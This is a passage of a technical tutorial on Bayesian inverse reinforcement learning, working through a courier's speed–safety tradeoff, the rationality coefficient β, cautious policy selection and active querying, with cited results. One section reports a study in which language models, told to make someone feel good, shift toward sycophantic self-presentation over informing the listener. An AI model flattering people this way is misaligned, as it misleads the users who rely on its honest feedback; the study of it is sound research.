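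The theorem also depends on a more serious unstated assumption, that all the candidate weight vectors share a common scale. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) on speed and safety. The mean is (0.55, 0.45), so the apprentice should take A over B. If we instead record safety in numbers ten times larger and rescale the weights to sum to one, the two candidates become (0.989, 0.011) and (0.714, 0.286), with a mean of (0.852, 0.148). Route B now returns ten units of safety and scores 1.48 against 0.85 for A, so the apprentice should take B.

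Rescaling has changed how much each candidate counts in the average, but not the candidates' preferences or probabilities. The choices of a perfect demonstrator cannot determine how much each candidate should count. Requiring the weights to sum to one is a convention, much like assuming that two people with opposite tastes care equally strongly. An analyst who relies on the mean should be able to defend the choice of units, and should check whether other reasonable units lead to the same advice.

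Even with a common scale, the theorem can give odd results. Suppose the courier can accept a route worth (0.6, 0.6) now or wait for choice 1, and w is equally likely to lie below 1/3 or above 2/3, with a uniform distribution within each range. Accepting now scores 0.6. Because the mean of w is 0.5, waiting and then taking A scores 0.45 on average, as does waiting and then taking B. Under the theorem, the courier should therefore accept at once, although a demonstrator with any of these weights would wait.

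That advice is correct if the apprentice must commit without learning more. But if it could first find out which side w lies on, it would wait and then take the matching route, for an average of 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75. The information adds 0.15, a quarter of the 0.6 the apprentice gets without it. The mean alone does not show this, because a posterior concentrated at w = 0.5 has the same mean but makes the information worthless.

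### Guarding against the bad cases

An apprentice that maximises the average return may do badly under some of the weights that remain plausible. A common alternative is to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst part of the posterior, such as the worst 10 per cent. Suppose w is uniform between 1/2 and 1, and the apprentice can take a fast route, (1, 0), or a balanced one, (0.6, 0.6). The fast route scores 0.75 on average but 0.525 in its worst tenth. The balanced route scores 0.6 for every w, so an apprentice that maximises CVaR takes it.

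Bajgar and colleagues compared the two rules in the 100 grid worlds where they tested QVIRL, their variational method. For each method, they derived one policy from the posterior mean and another by maximising the CVaR. They then scored every policy under the true reward and under ValueWalk's posterior. Posterior averages can exceed 100, the optimal policy's return under the true reward, because some of the sampled rewards are higher than the true ones.

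| Policy | True return | Average over posterior | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Caution raised QVIRL's return in the worst tenth by only 0.7 points, well within the standard errors of about 3, and lowered its mean return by 16.8. ValueWalk had a better tradeoff, gaining 2.2 points in the worst tenth and losing 4.4 on average. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. They also write that caution lowered the mean return for all methods, but AVRIL's rose from 5.4 to 27.1, presumably because its posterior mean was such a poor guide.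 The truly optimal policy looks risky under the posterior because it crosses states that the demonstrations hardly cover, where the reward could be negative.

A defect of the CVaR of the return is that adding the same amount of one objective to every option can change which option scores highest. In the courier example, adding three units of safety to both routes gives returns of (1, 3) and (0.6, 3.6) and leaves the difference between them unchanged. But the worst cases are now those with w near 1, where safety counts for little, and the fast route scores 1.05 in its worst tenth against 0.675 for the balanced one. The cautious apprentice therefore switches to the fast route.

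Regret, the gap between the best available score and the score obtained, avoids this because a bonus added to both scores cancels out. In the worst tenth of cases, the fast route has an average regret of 0.075 and the balanced route 0.375, with or without the extra safety. Limiting regret therefore seems a better way to choose between policies than guarding against low returns. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) set such a target in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call a policy probably approximately correct (PAC) if its regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If no policy meets the target, the apprentice needs more evidence.

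### Asking the demonstrator

An analyst who can choose the next question can ask an informative one instead of waiting for an informative choice to come up. Bıyık and colleagues pick the question with the largest expected information gain about the weights, which is the analyst's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the analyst knew the weights. The remaining uncertainty measures how hard the question is for the person answering. Suppose w is uniform between 1/2 and 1 and the courier has β = 5. The table gives all quantities in bits.

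| Routes offered | Analyst's uncertainty | Left if w were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (0, 3) | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.3) | 1.00 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| Two identical routes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The questions in the first and third rows test the same exchange rate, but the small amounts make the answer almost random. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. An older rule, volume removal, favors questions whose answers the analyst considers equally likely. It therefore rates three of these four questions as equally good, including the one with identical routes. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options is always among the rule's best choices.

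They also argue that demonstrations should come before questions, since the questions can then target whatever the demonstrations left uncertain. Their proof compares whole series of questions, but the method picks each question only for its immediate gain, which does not always produce the best series. The proof therefore strictly covers only a single question, though the advice is still sensible.

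Their method stops asking questions when the cost of the best question exceeds its information gain. This requires deciding how much a bit of information is worth, which is hard. Asking the waiting courier "A or B?" raises the expected score by 0.15 if the courier answers reliably, and that increase is much easier to compare with the cost of interrupting someone.

More information about the weights does not always help in choosing an action. If we know that w is above 0.7, we know that C is better than D, and a more precise estimate would not change that decision. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for choosing such questions, includes rules based on regret and on Thompson sampling for users who want the best behaviour more than an accurate reward.

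Bajgar and colleagues make the same distinction when choosing where the next demonstration should start. Their Reward-EIG rule maximises the expected information about the reward. PAC-EIG instead maximises the expected information about whether the apprentice's action in each state is correct, nearly correct or wrong compared with each alternative.

Both rules were tested in a small world with a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert's choice there is always unpredictable. A previous rule by Kweon and colleagues, which selects states where the expert's action is unpredictable, selected the jail for every demonstration and gained no useful information. Both new rules found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

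In a grid of 100 states with only two starting points, one version of PAC-EIG often reached zero regret within 50 questions, well ahead of the other methods. This version gives more weight to the states the apprentice visits. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG, so most of the advantage came from ignoring states the apprentice rarely visits. With starting points spread evenly over a grid of 64 states, the two kinds of rule performed about equally well.

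PAC-EIG also has a bound on the expected number of questions, the first such bound for noisy demonstrators. The bound is extremely loose. For a grid of 100 states with four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9, and ε and δ both set to 0.1, it gives about 1.5 trillion questions.

Choosing good questions depends on how accurately the posterior represents uncertainty. When Bajgar and colleagues used Reward-EIG with three different posteriors, QVIRL learned almost as quickly as ValueWalk, while the overconfident AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 questions.

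### Weights inferred from language models

Researchers have begun to infer tradeoffs from trained systems whose objective weights nobody wrote down. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) has language models choose between options with several attributes and fits a multinomial logit (the Boltzmann model with linear scores) to their choices. It then converts the coefficients into willingness to pay, an exchange rate between each attribute and money. The rates differ between models and shift systematically when the prompt describes the user or the user's past choices. An inferred rate may therefore hold only for the prompt used to infer it.

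Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, computed a posterior over such weights using a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had developed for people. In each scenario, someone asks for an opinion of, say, a cake that the speaker privately rates from one to five stars. The language model picks one of eight replies, which are four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

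The speaker's score for a reply is a weighted sum of three objectives. The informational objective rewards replies that let the listener work out the true rating, and the social objective rewards replies that make the listener infer a high one. The presentational objective rewards replies that make the speaker appear to balance honesty and kindness in a particular proportion, φ, which ranges from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative. The speaker chooses replies according to the Boltzmann formula, and the researchers inferred its rationality coefficient together with the weights and φ. They used a uniform prior and four Markov chains, each with 2,000 samples after warm-up, and fitted 104 replies for each of the five ratings.

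The commercial models, from 2024 and 2025, had average rationality coefficients of 3.5 for Anthropic (95 per cent interval 3.1 to 3.9), 6.2 for Google (5.5 to 6.9) and 4.8 for OpenAI (3.9 to 5.7). Models with a low reasoning budget had a φ 0.23 higher than models without one, so they presented themselves as more informative. But the models without reasoning were also different or older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the difference is hard to attribute to reasoning alone. φ did not differ significantly between low and medium budgets, where the model stayed the same.

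When told to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, all three families shifted sharply towards a low φ, a high presentational weight and low weights on actually informing or pleasing the listener. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy. People given similar instructions changed much less, with a φ of 0.49 when they aimed to inform and 0.37 when they aimed to be kind.

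The researchers also followed two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, through eight training runs that combined two sets of preference data with two training methods. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the method.

These weights, like the courier's, have to be interpreted in their units. The informational objective is the logarithm of a probability, while the social objective is measured in stars. Equal weights mean that the speaker would accept a 2.7-fold drop in the listener's probability of inferring the true rating to raise the inferred rating by one star, which is not the same as valuing honesty and kindness equally.

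The intervals may also be too narrow, because the likelihood treats the replies as independent even though they came from only 13 scenarios repeated with different names. On held-out replies, the fitted parameters had a mean squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. The fit therefore has some predictive value, but random parameters are easy to beat.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred weights on language models' internal text features rather than on named objectives, so their posterior gives no exchange rates between objectives. But their results show that acting on a posterior mean too early can fail. They trained models to avoid toxic language, paired each trained model's replies with those of the original, and updated a Gaussian posterior over five rounds of data. They then used the posterior mean as the reward for training the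 original Llama-3.2-1B. The mean from the first round led to meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And", which contained no toxic words. The means from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

They measured progress by the logarithm of the posterior's volume, which fell from −196 with one round to −897 with all five. This is a total over every feature, so it can fall a long way while the uncertainty in each weight shrinks only a little. If the prior variance was 1 and there were 2,048 features (the width of this model's embeddings), the typical weight still had about 80 per cent of its prior standard deviation after five rounds. The approximation also treats the weights as independent. For the driver whose time and fuel savings always coincide, it would give a narrow range for each weight and not show the line of equally good combinations.

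## How the rationality coefficient changes the inferred weights

The estimate of 0.61 for the courier's weight on speed assumed that β was 5, and a longer record does not remove that assumption. Suppose the courier faces choice 1 two hundred times and takes A in 150 of them. A still makes up three quarters of the record, so the likelihood is again highest where β(2w − 1) = ln 3, and the best-fitting weight is

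w = 0.5 + 0.549/β

If β is below ln 3, about 1.10, the formula gives a value above 1, so the best fit is w = 1. The table also gives approximate 95 per cent credible intervals for w under a uniform prior, for records of three lengths with the same proportions of A and B. For β = 1, the posterior is concentrated near w = 1, so each interval covers the top 95 per cent of the posterior probability.

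| Assumed β | Best-fitting w | Units of safety per unit of speed | 20 trips | 200 trips | 2,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | no limit | 0.57 to 1 | 0.87 to 1 | 0.97 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 3.4 | 0.54 to 0.98 | 0.70 to 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.610 | 1.6 | 0.52 to 0.73 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.555 | 1.2 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.57 | 0.55 to 0.56 |

With 20 trips, four analysts who assume different values of β all have intervals for w that include 0.6. With 200 trips, no two of the intervals overlap, and with 2,000, each analyst is almost certain of a different value of w.

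At every β above 1.10, some value of w gives A a probability of exactly 75 per cent, so the last three rows fit equally well, and the quality of the fit cannot settle the disagreement between them. The record can rule out only very low values of β. At β = 0.5, for example, even a courier that cared only about speed would take A about 124 times in 200.

At β = 0 the likelihood is the same for every w, so the posterior equals the prior. As β grows without limit, a courier with any w other than 1/2 would always take the same route, so the w inferred from a record containing both routes approaches 1/2. The interval also shrinks as β grows, and at β = 100 the same 200 trips give 0.504 to 0.507.

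Between these extremes, the estimate rises and then falls as β increases. With a uniform prior and 200 trips, the posterior mean is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.58 at β = 0.01, 0.89 at β = 0.1, 0.95 at β = 1 and 0.61 at β = 5. An analyst who lowers β from a high value such as 5 to be cautious will therefore reach the most extreme weights long before the estimate returns to the prior mean.

### Direction and length

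We can infer only the product βw from behaviour, a vector with one entry for speed and one for safety. Choice 1 fixes the difference between the entries at 1.10, and they sum to β because the weights sum to one. The entries are therefore 1.55 and 0.45 when β = 2, and 5.55 and 4.45 when β = 10. A difference of 1.10 is large relative to a sum of 2 but small relative to a sum of 10, so the inferred weights are far apart when β = 2 and nearly equal when β = 10.

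A second kind of choice can fix the direction of the vector without any assumption about β. Suppose the courier also faces choice 2, where C returns (1, 0) and D returns (0, 2), and takes D 140 times out of 200. Twice the safety entry minus the speed entry must then be ln(7/3), about 0.85. Together with the difference of 1.10, this gives a speed entry of 3.04 and a safety entry of 1.95.

If the weight vector can have any length, an analyst who assumes β = 2 divides these entries by 2 and gets weights of (1.52, 0.97). Assuming β = 5 gives (0.61, 0.39), and assuming β = 10 gives (0.30, 0.19). In all three cases, a unit of speed is worth 1.56 units of safety. The wrong β changes only the length of the vector, so the advice to an apprentice stays the same.

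On the simplex, an error in β changes the direction of the inferred weight vector because its scale is fixed. The weights sum to 1, so the entries 3.04 and 1.95, which sum to 4.99, are compatible only with a β of about 5. With any other β, no weight vector on the simplex reproduces both frequencies, and the best fit is a compromise between them.

| Assumed β | Best w from choice 1 | Best w from choice 2 | Best w from both |
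|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.384 | 0.584 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.525 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| 10 | 0.555 | 0.638 | 0.618 |

Setting β too low moves the estimate away from the weight at which the courier would be indifferent between the two routes, and setting it too high moves the estimate towards it. The indifference point is 1/2 in choice 1 and 2/3 in choice 2, on either side of 0.61, so the two errors have opposite signs and nearly cancel when the analyst uses both choices. Observing tradeoffs on both sides of the likely weight is probably the easiest way to protect against a wrong β.

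The unit ball lets the length of the weight vector vary only up to 1. The vector (3.04, 1.95) has a Euclidean length of 3.6, so if the assumed β is below 3.6, the weights that fit lie outside the ball. Some of the error in β then shows up in the direction of the inferred weights, as it does on the simplex.

### What a wrong β leaves intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an analyst who assumes the wrong β still learns a reward that ranks all policies correctly. This is consistent with the first table because their theorem allows the reward to have any scale.

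The proof starts from the conditions under which two rewards rank all policies in the same way. This happens only if some combination of three changes turns one reward into the other:

- multiplying the reward by a positive constant
- potential shaping, which gives a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves
- moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

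A Boltzmann demonstrator's choices depend on β times the advantage of each action, which is its Q-value minus the best Q-value in that state. The second and third changes don't affect the advantages, and the first has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying β. To an analyst who assumes β = 2, a demonstrator with β = 5 therefore looks like one whose rewards are all 2.5 times as large. This holds even if the true β varies with the reward, as it would if couriers that valued safety also chose more carefully.

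The Boltzmann model is guaranteed to recover the full ranking of policies despite this error, but no other. If the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often, the learned reward still has the right optimal policies, whatever the exact pattern of mistakes. In choice 1 the courier takes A most often, so the best-fitting w is above 1/2 at every positive β. By contrast, Skalse and Abate find that a model that assumes the demonstrator makes no mistakes is not robust to any misspecification.

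These theorems describe what happens with unlimited data. They also apply to restricted sets of rewards, such as weighted sums of known objectives, but only if the analyst's model can reproduce every policy that the demonstrator might follow. Suppose the true β is 5 and the record contains only choice 1. A courier with w = 1 would take A 99 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes β = 10 can match this with w = 0.75, so the condition holds and the theorem guarantees the right ranking of A and B. The guarantee does not cover choice 2, which the courier never faced. An analyst who assumes β = 2 cannot match any frequency above 88 per cent, so the condition fails even for choice 1.

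With both choices in the record, the condition fails for every wrong β. On the simplex, three times the log-odds of taking A plus twice the log-odds of taking D always equals β, because the terms in w cancel, so two couriers with different values of β never have the same probabilities in both choices. In a longer treatment, Skalse and Abate explain informally that any set of rewards in which no two rank the policies in the same way is one dimension short of covering all policies. On the simplex, the missing dimension is the length of the weight vector.

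Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for identical rankings of policies, to 1. A wrong β produces a distance of 0, but their analysis gives no such guarantee for a slightly wrong discount factor. The bad cases rely on potential shaping, which an analyst who knows the objectives is usually not free to add. Suppose the courier can accept (0.6, 0.6) now or wait for choice 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting for A becomes worthwhile at a speed weight of 2/3, and wrongly assuming 0.8 raises that threshold to 3/4. This error is real but bounded. If every route ends the trip, the discount factor has no effect.

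### Three propositions about guessing low

An analyst who constrains the weights to the simplex still has to choose a value of β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) advises underestimating β rather than overestimating it, and supports this with three propositions.

The first proposition, that the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for an optimal person whatever β the analyst assumes, is false. If it were true, a low guess for β would do no harm when the demonstrator is reliable. The proof leaves out the normaliser and also contains an invalid step. Under the true reward, an optimal person's choice scores at least as high as the alternatives, but it does not follow that no other reward gives that choice a higher score. For example, route A scores 0.61 for a courier with w = 0.61, but it would score 1 if w were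 1.

The proposition still fails when the normaliser is included. Suppose this courier never makes mistakes and takes A every time. The probability of A under the model rises with w, so the best fit is w = 1 at any finite positive β. At β = 5, a run of 20 A's is about 270 times as probable at w = 1 as at the true weight. The proposition holds for this courier only at β = 0, where every weight fits equally well, and in the limit of infinite β, where every weight above 1/2 fits equally well.

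With choice 2 added to the record, the failure can change the advice. A perfect courier with w = 0.61 always takes A and always takes D. If it faces the two choices equally often, the best-fitting w is 0.58 at β = 5, 0.53 at β = 2 and 0.46 at β = 1. The last value implies that B is better than A, although the courier never took B. This happens whenever the assumed β is below 2 ln 2, about 1.39. When β is low, mistakes reduce the likelihood only slightly, so the best fit favours weights that make the courier's total gain large, even if they turn some choices into errors. Taking A over B gains one unit of speed and loses one of safety, while taking D over C gains two units of safety and loses one of speed. The net gain is one unit of safety, so the estimate moves towards safety as β falls. Below β = 0.25, the best fit gives speed no weight.

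The second proposition is that the analyst becomes more confident (the posterior has lower entropy) as the assumed β rises. The argument covers only the two extremes. At β = 0 the posterior is the prior, and as β goes to infinity the posterior keeps only rewards under which the observed choice is best. Entropy need not fall all the way between these extremes, although Ghosal and colleagues conclude that it does. Suppose the courier takes A on all 20 trips and the prior is uniform. The posterior standard deviation of w falls from 0.29 at β = 0 to 0.08 at β = 5, but then rises towards 0.14 as β grows without limit, because the posterior spreads out over every weight above 1/2. Entropy also falls and then rises. The proposition describes the mixed record of 150 A and 50 B well once β exceeds 2, since the interval then keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/β.

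The third proposition states that a suboptimal choice has probability at most exp(−β × loss) under the true reward, where the loss is the gap in score between the best option and the one taken. The courier with w = 0.61 loses 0.22 by taking B. Its true weight gives B a probability of 0.39 at β = 2, 0.25 at β = 5 and 0.10 at β = 10, so a single mistake lowers the likelihood of the true weight more when β is high. With three or more options the bound still holds, but the probability can rise with β before it falls, as it does when one option is terrible and the person picks the second best. The posterior also depends on the likelihood of the other weights, so a mistake moves the estimate only when some other weight explains it better.

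### What the simulations found

Ghosal and colleagues tested the advice in grid worlds of 100 squares, where each square had one of four colours and one corner was the goal. The unknown reward was a vector with one number per colour. They fixed its Euclidean length at 1, so the length could not compensate for a wrong β here either. After five pieces of feedback, they computed the posterior exactly on a grid of 1,000 reward vectors.

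The simulated person gave feedback by moving through the grid (a demonstration), choosing the better of two trajectories (a comparison) or picking the point at which a robot should halt (an emergency stop). For each form of feedback, Ghosal and colleagues varied the true β and ran the inference with the true value, a fitted value or a default of 1. They mainly measured the regret of the policy that is best for the posterior mean reward, scaled so that the optimal policy has a regret of 0 and random behaviour 1.

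The default coefficient gave much higher regret than the other two values when it was too high because the person was very noisy, but all three gave about the same regret when the person was more reliable than the default implied. These results support guessing a low coefficient.

By a second measure, the squared distance between the true and inferred reward vectors, a default β that was too low did worse than the true β, even though its policy was about as good. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that adding a constant to a reward can leave behaviour unchanged. Averaging may also play a part. A low β leaves the posterior wide, and the mean of many unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1. A mean that points in the right direction but has half the right length has a squared distance of 0.25 and no regret. The squared distance therefore cannot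 show whether the exchange rates were wrong or only the length. Low regret does not show that the inferred weights are right either, since many different weights can lead to the same policy.

A walk through a coloured grid also presents many tradeoffs, probably with thresholds on several sides of the true reward. Such variety made a wrong β much less harmful in the courier's case, so the simulations are a poor guide to records that repeat a single tradeoff.

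β also affects the weights indirectly when the analyst uses it to decide what to ask. With the same β for all three forms of feedback, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative when β was high and comparisons had the advantage when it was low. A noisy person who can do anything will often do something that reveals little, whereas a comparison can limit the person to two options that differ in a useful way. They then gave the simulated person a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, and used either the true values or the default at each of two stages, choosing the question and interpreting the answer. Here it was particularly important to have the right values when choosing the question. In another test, where the default was too high for every form and demonstrations were the most reliable, the values used for interpretation had a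 significant effect.

A wrong β could also lead an analyst to ask the courier uninformative questions. The earlier question about (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.3) yields only 0.015 bits of information when β is 5. An analyst who assumed β = 100 would expect 0.76 bits and might well ask it.

### A test that measured predictions

Bajgar and colleagues examined the same issue for QVIRL, their variational method. They chose four values of β that produced clearly different behaviour in grid worlds, from random to optimal. They trained QVIRL with every combination of true and assumed β, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. With little data, the method did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one. With more data, the pattern changed, and the assumed β explained more of the variation in the results. Slightly underestimating β seemed better than overestimating it.

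They measured the difference between the probabilities that the demonstrator and the trained model gave to the truly best action, in states outside the demonstrations. This tests predicted actions, not weights. With 150 A in 200 trips in choice 1, analysts who assume β = 2, 5 and 10 all predict that the courier will take A 75 per cent of the time, although their exchange rates range from 3.4 to 1.2, so a test of predictions in that choice would give all three the same score. Predicting actions in new states is a more demanding test only if those states offer different tradeoffs.

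QVIRL's Gaussian prior does not fix the length of the reward vector. A change in length can therefore partly compensate for a wrong β, and the prior determines how much. The same error could distort weights on the simplex more, because their sum is fixed.

### When a low guess helps

We can test the advice on the courier example. Suppose the true values are β = 5 and w = 0.61, and the courier chose A on 150 of 200 trips in choice 1. An analyst who guesses too low, with β = 2, infers w = 0.775 and sends the apprentice along C in choice 2. The courier values C at 0.61 and D at 0.78, so this guess loses 0.17. If the analyst instead guesses too high, with β = 10, the inferred weight is w = 0.555 and the analyst correctly chooses D.

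The high guess for β can also lead to wrong advice. Suppose the apprentice must choose between one unit of speed and x units of safety. The analyst who assumed β = 10 gives the wrong advice when x is between 1.25 and 1.56, with a loss of at most 0.12. The analyst who assumed β = 2 gives the wrong advice when x is between 1.56 and 3.44, and the loss can reach 0.73. At β = 1, the best-fitting weight on safety is zero, so the apprentice would give up any amount of safety for a little speed. When the record is long but covers only one tradeoff, assuming a low β is not cautious, because it exaggerates whichever preference the record shows.

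The advice works better when the analyst has a good prior and very few observations. For example, the Dirichlet prior with parameters (6, 4) gives w a mean of 0.6. Suppose the analyst sees only one trip, on which the courier takes B by mistake, as happens about one time in four. The posterior mean of w is 0.55 if the analyst assumes β = 2, 0.49 at β = 5 and 0.44 at β = 10. The analyst still recommends A, the better route for this courier, only at β = 2. A low β discounts the evidence, which helps when the evidence is a mistake and the prior is sound. After 200 trips the mistakes have averaged out, and the data count for far more than the prior.

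Even with a single trip, the low guess does better only because this trip was misleading. Averaged over all couriers drawn from the prior who would take B on their first trip, B is very slightly the better recommendation, as the posterior mean of 0.49 implies. If the prior and the rest of the model are right, no wrong β can give a higher average return than the true one. So when a deliberate underestimate of β does best in an experiment, it may be compensating for another problem. The prior may not match the test problems, an approximate posterior may be too narrow, or the performance measure may reward something other than good decisions.

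## Fixing or estimating the rationality coefficient

An analyst who does not know β can deal with it in four ways, which the table lists in order of increasing effort.

| Approach | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional value, such as 1 | Nothing | The value may have nothing to do with the demonstrator or the units |
| A range of values | A few reruns of the inference | Important conclusions may change within the range |
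| Joint estimation of β and the weights | Choices with different exchange rates | If all the choices have the same exchange rate, the prior decides the answer |
| Calibration | A demonstrator willing to pursue a known objective | β may be different when the demonstrator pursues its own objectives |

### A conventional value

Most analysts fix β in advance. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the usual Boltzmann model sets β to 1, and Bajgar and colleagues write that most current Bayesian methods require the designer to specify it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a multi-demonstrator method that can set each demonstrator's β in advance from a declared level of suboptimality.

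The meaning of β = 1 depends on the units. In choice 1, it implies that a courier that cares only about speed takes A just 73 per cent of the time. If the analyst records both objectives in numbers ten times larger, β = 1 implies that the same courier takes A more than 99.99 per cent of the time. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) concludes that a claim about the right temperature, 1/β, is vacuous until someone fixes the scale of the rewards.

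β is easier to interpret as an average loss. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that, for a given reward and set of options, each β corresponds to one average shortfall from the best option. In choice 1, a courier with w = 0.61 loses an average of 0.086 per trip at β = 2, 0.055 at β = 5 and 0.022 at β = 10. A company might know roughly how much its couriers lose through mistakes and could choose β to match. But the conversion depends on the weights, which the analyst is trying to find. At β = 5, a courier with w = 0.8 loses only 0.028.

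### Calibration on a known objective

In calibration, the analyst chooses the reward that the demonstrator pursues, so β is the only unknown. Suppose the courier earns 0.8 for each unit of speed and 0.2 for each unit of safety. Route A then has a reward 0.6 higher than route B, and the log-odds of taking A are 0.6β. If the courier takes A on 95 of 100 trips, the log-odds are ln 19, or about 2.94, so β is about 4.9.

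The known reward has to make one route moderately better than the other. With equal weights the two routes are equally good, so the choices provide no information about β. If the gap is very large, the demonstrator makes hardly any mistakes from which to estimate β. For a choice between two options, the most informative reward gap is about 2.4/β, at which the demonstrator errs about one time in twelve.

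Ghosal and colleagues fitted β by maximum likelihood to five pieces of feedback on each of four random rewards. In simulation, the fitted values had average errors of 0.05 to 0.06. They then tried the method on seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards on a coloured grid.

Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrations hard. The grid advanced six steps a second, and anyone who failed to press a key in time kept moving in the same direction. Comparisons were easy because they had no time limit and came with a drawing of each path and a count of the steps spent on each colour. For each of the five rewards, the researchers fitted β to a person's feedback on the other four and then tried to infer the one left out.

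The fitted β gave better results than a default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for active learning (p = 0.0001), in which the program chose which kind of feedback to request. It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The p-values may be too small, because the 35 trials came from only seven people and trials from the same person are not independent.

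A more important limitation is that the fifth reward was also assigned, with the score on the screen. The study therefore shows that β carries over from one assigned reward to another, but an analyst usually needs it to carry over to what people want for themselves. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to "incept" a reward into someone's head. For example, a driver who earns points for speed may still avoid a street that feels dangerous.

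The stakes may differ too. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out that a highly rational agent playing for low stakes looks the same as an irrational one playing for high stakes. If people care less about points than about getting home safely, a β fitted to points will be too low for their real driving.

Calibration can also fail when people are systematically biased, though this depends on the bias. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were both short-sighted and overly influenced by extreme rewards. Normalised regret was 0.37 with the default β and 0.11 with the fitted one, compared with 0.05 for an analyst who modelled the biases exactly. But fitting β did not help with optimists, who overestimate the probability of good outcomes. Their best-fitting β varied more between rewards, so the calibrated value poorly predicted the best β for the next reward.

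Calibration is much easier with a trained agent because the analyst can set its reward and retrain it. Sometimes the analyst can also set β directly. For example, Bajgar and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft and drive on a simulated highway, then sampled their actions at β = 3 and β = 5 respectively. An analyst who can read the agent's action probabilities doesn't need to estimate them from a limited number of choices. Ghosal and colleagues describe how to find the β whose Boltzmann policy is closest to a fully known policy, which is a quick search over a single number.

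For the courier robot, an analyst could train copies of it on several known weight vectors and fit β to each copy. Retraining may change how reliably the robot chooses, so if the fitted values differ widely, using the whole range is safer than using the average.

### Estimating β and the weights together

Joint estimation needs no known reward, but it does need varied choices. In choice 1 the log-odds of taking A are β(2w − 1), and in choice 2 the log-odds of taking C are β(3w − 2). Multiplying the first by three and the second by two and subtracting removes w:

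β = 3 × (log-odds of A) − 2 × (log-odds of C)

Suppose the courier takes A 75 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.10. If it also takes C 57 per cent of the time, the log-odds of C are 0.28, so β is about 2.7 and w is 0.70. If it takes C only 30 per cent of the time, the log-odds are −0.85, so β is about 5.0 and w is 0.61. A unit of speed is worth 2.3 units of safety in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

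With 200 trips for each choice, the second record gives β a standard error of about 0.6 and w a standard error of 0.009. Estimating β, rather than fixing it at its true value, barely increases the standard error of w here.

The exchange rates need to be well separated, though. If D offered 1.1 units of safety instead of 2, the two choices would be almost the same, and the standard error of β would be about 4.6. Bringing it back to 0.6 would take about 64 times as many trips.

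If the courier only ever faces choice 1, the analyst can still put a prior on β and compute a joint posterior, but the prior on β then determines much of the result. Suppose β lies between 1 and 10, the prior on β is uniform in log β, and the prior on w is uniform. However long the record, the posterior on w is then uniform between 0.555 and 1, and C is better than D with probability 75 per cent. If the prior on β is instead proportional to exp(−β), that probability is 95 per cent.

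Kaufmann and colleagues state that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward. This is true if the weight vector can have any length, because behaviour then depends only on the product βw. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that when β is known, a Boltzmann demonstrator's policy also determines the scale of the reward.

Requiring the weights to sum to one also fixes the scale, because β is then the sum of the entries of βw. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models, shows that choices then identify β and w separately if the differences in return between the options span the whole space of objectives. With two objectives, this takes two choices that trade them off at different rates, and with ten it takes at least ten suitable choices.

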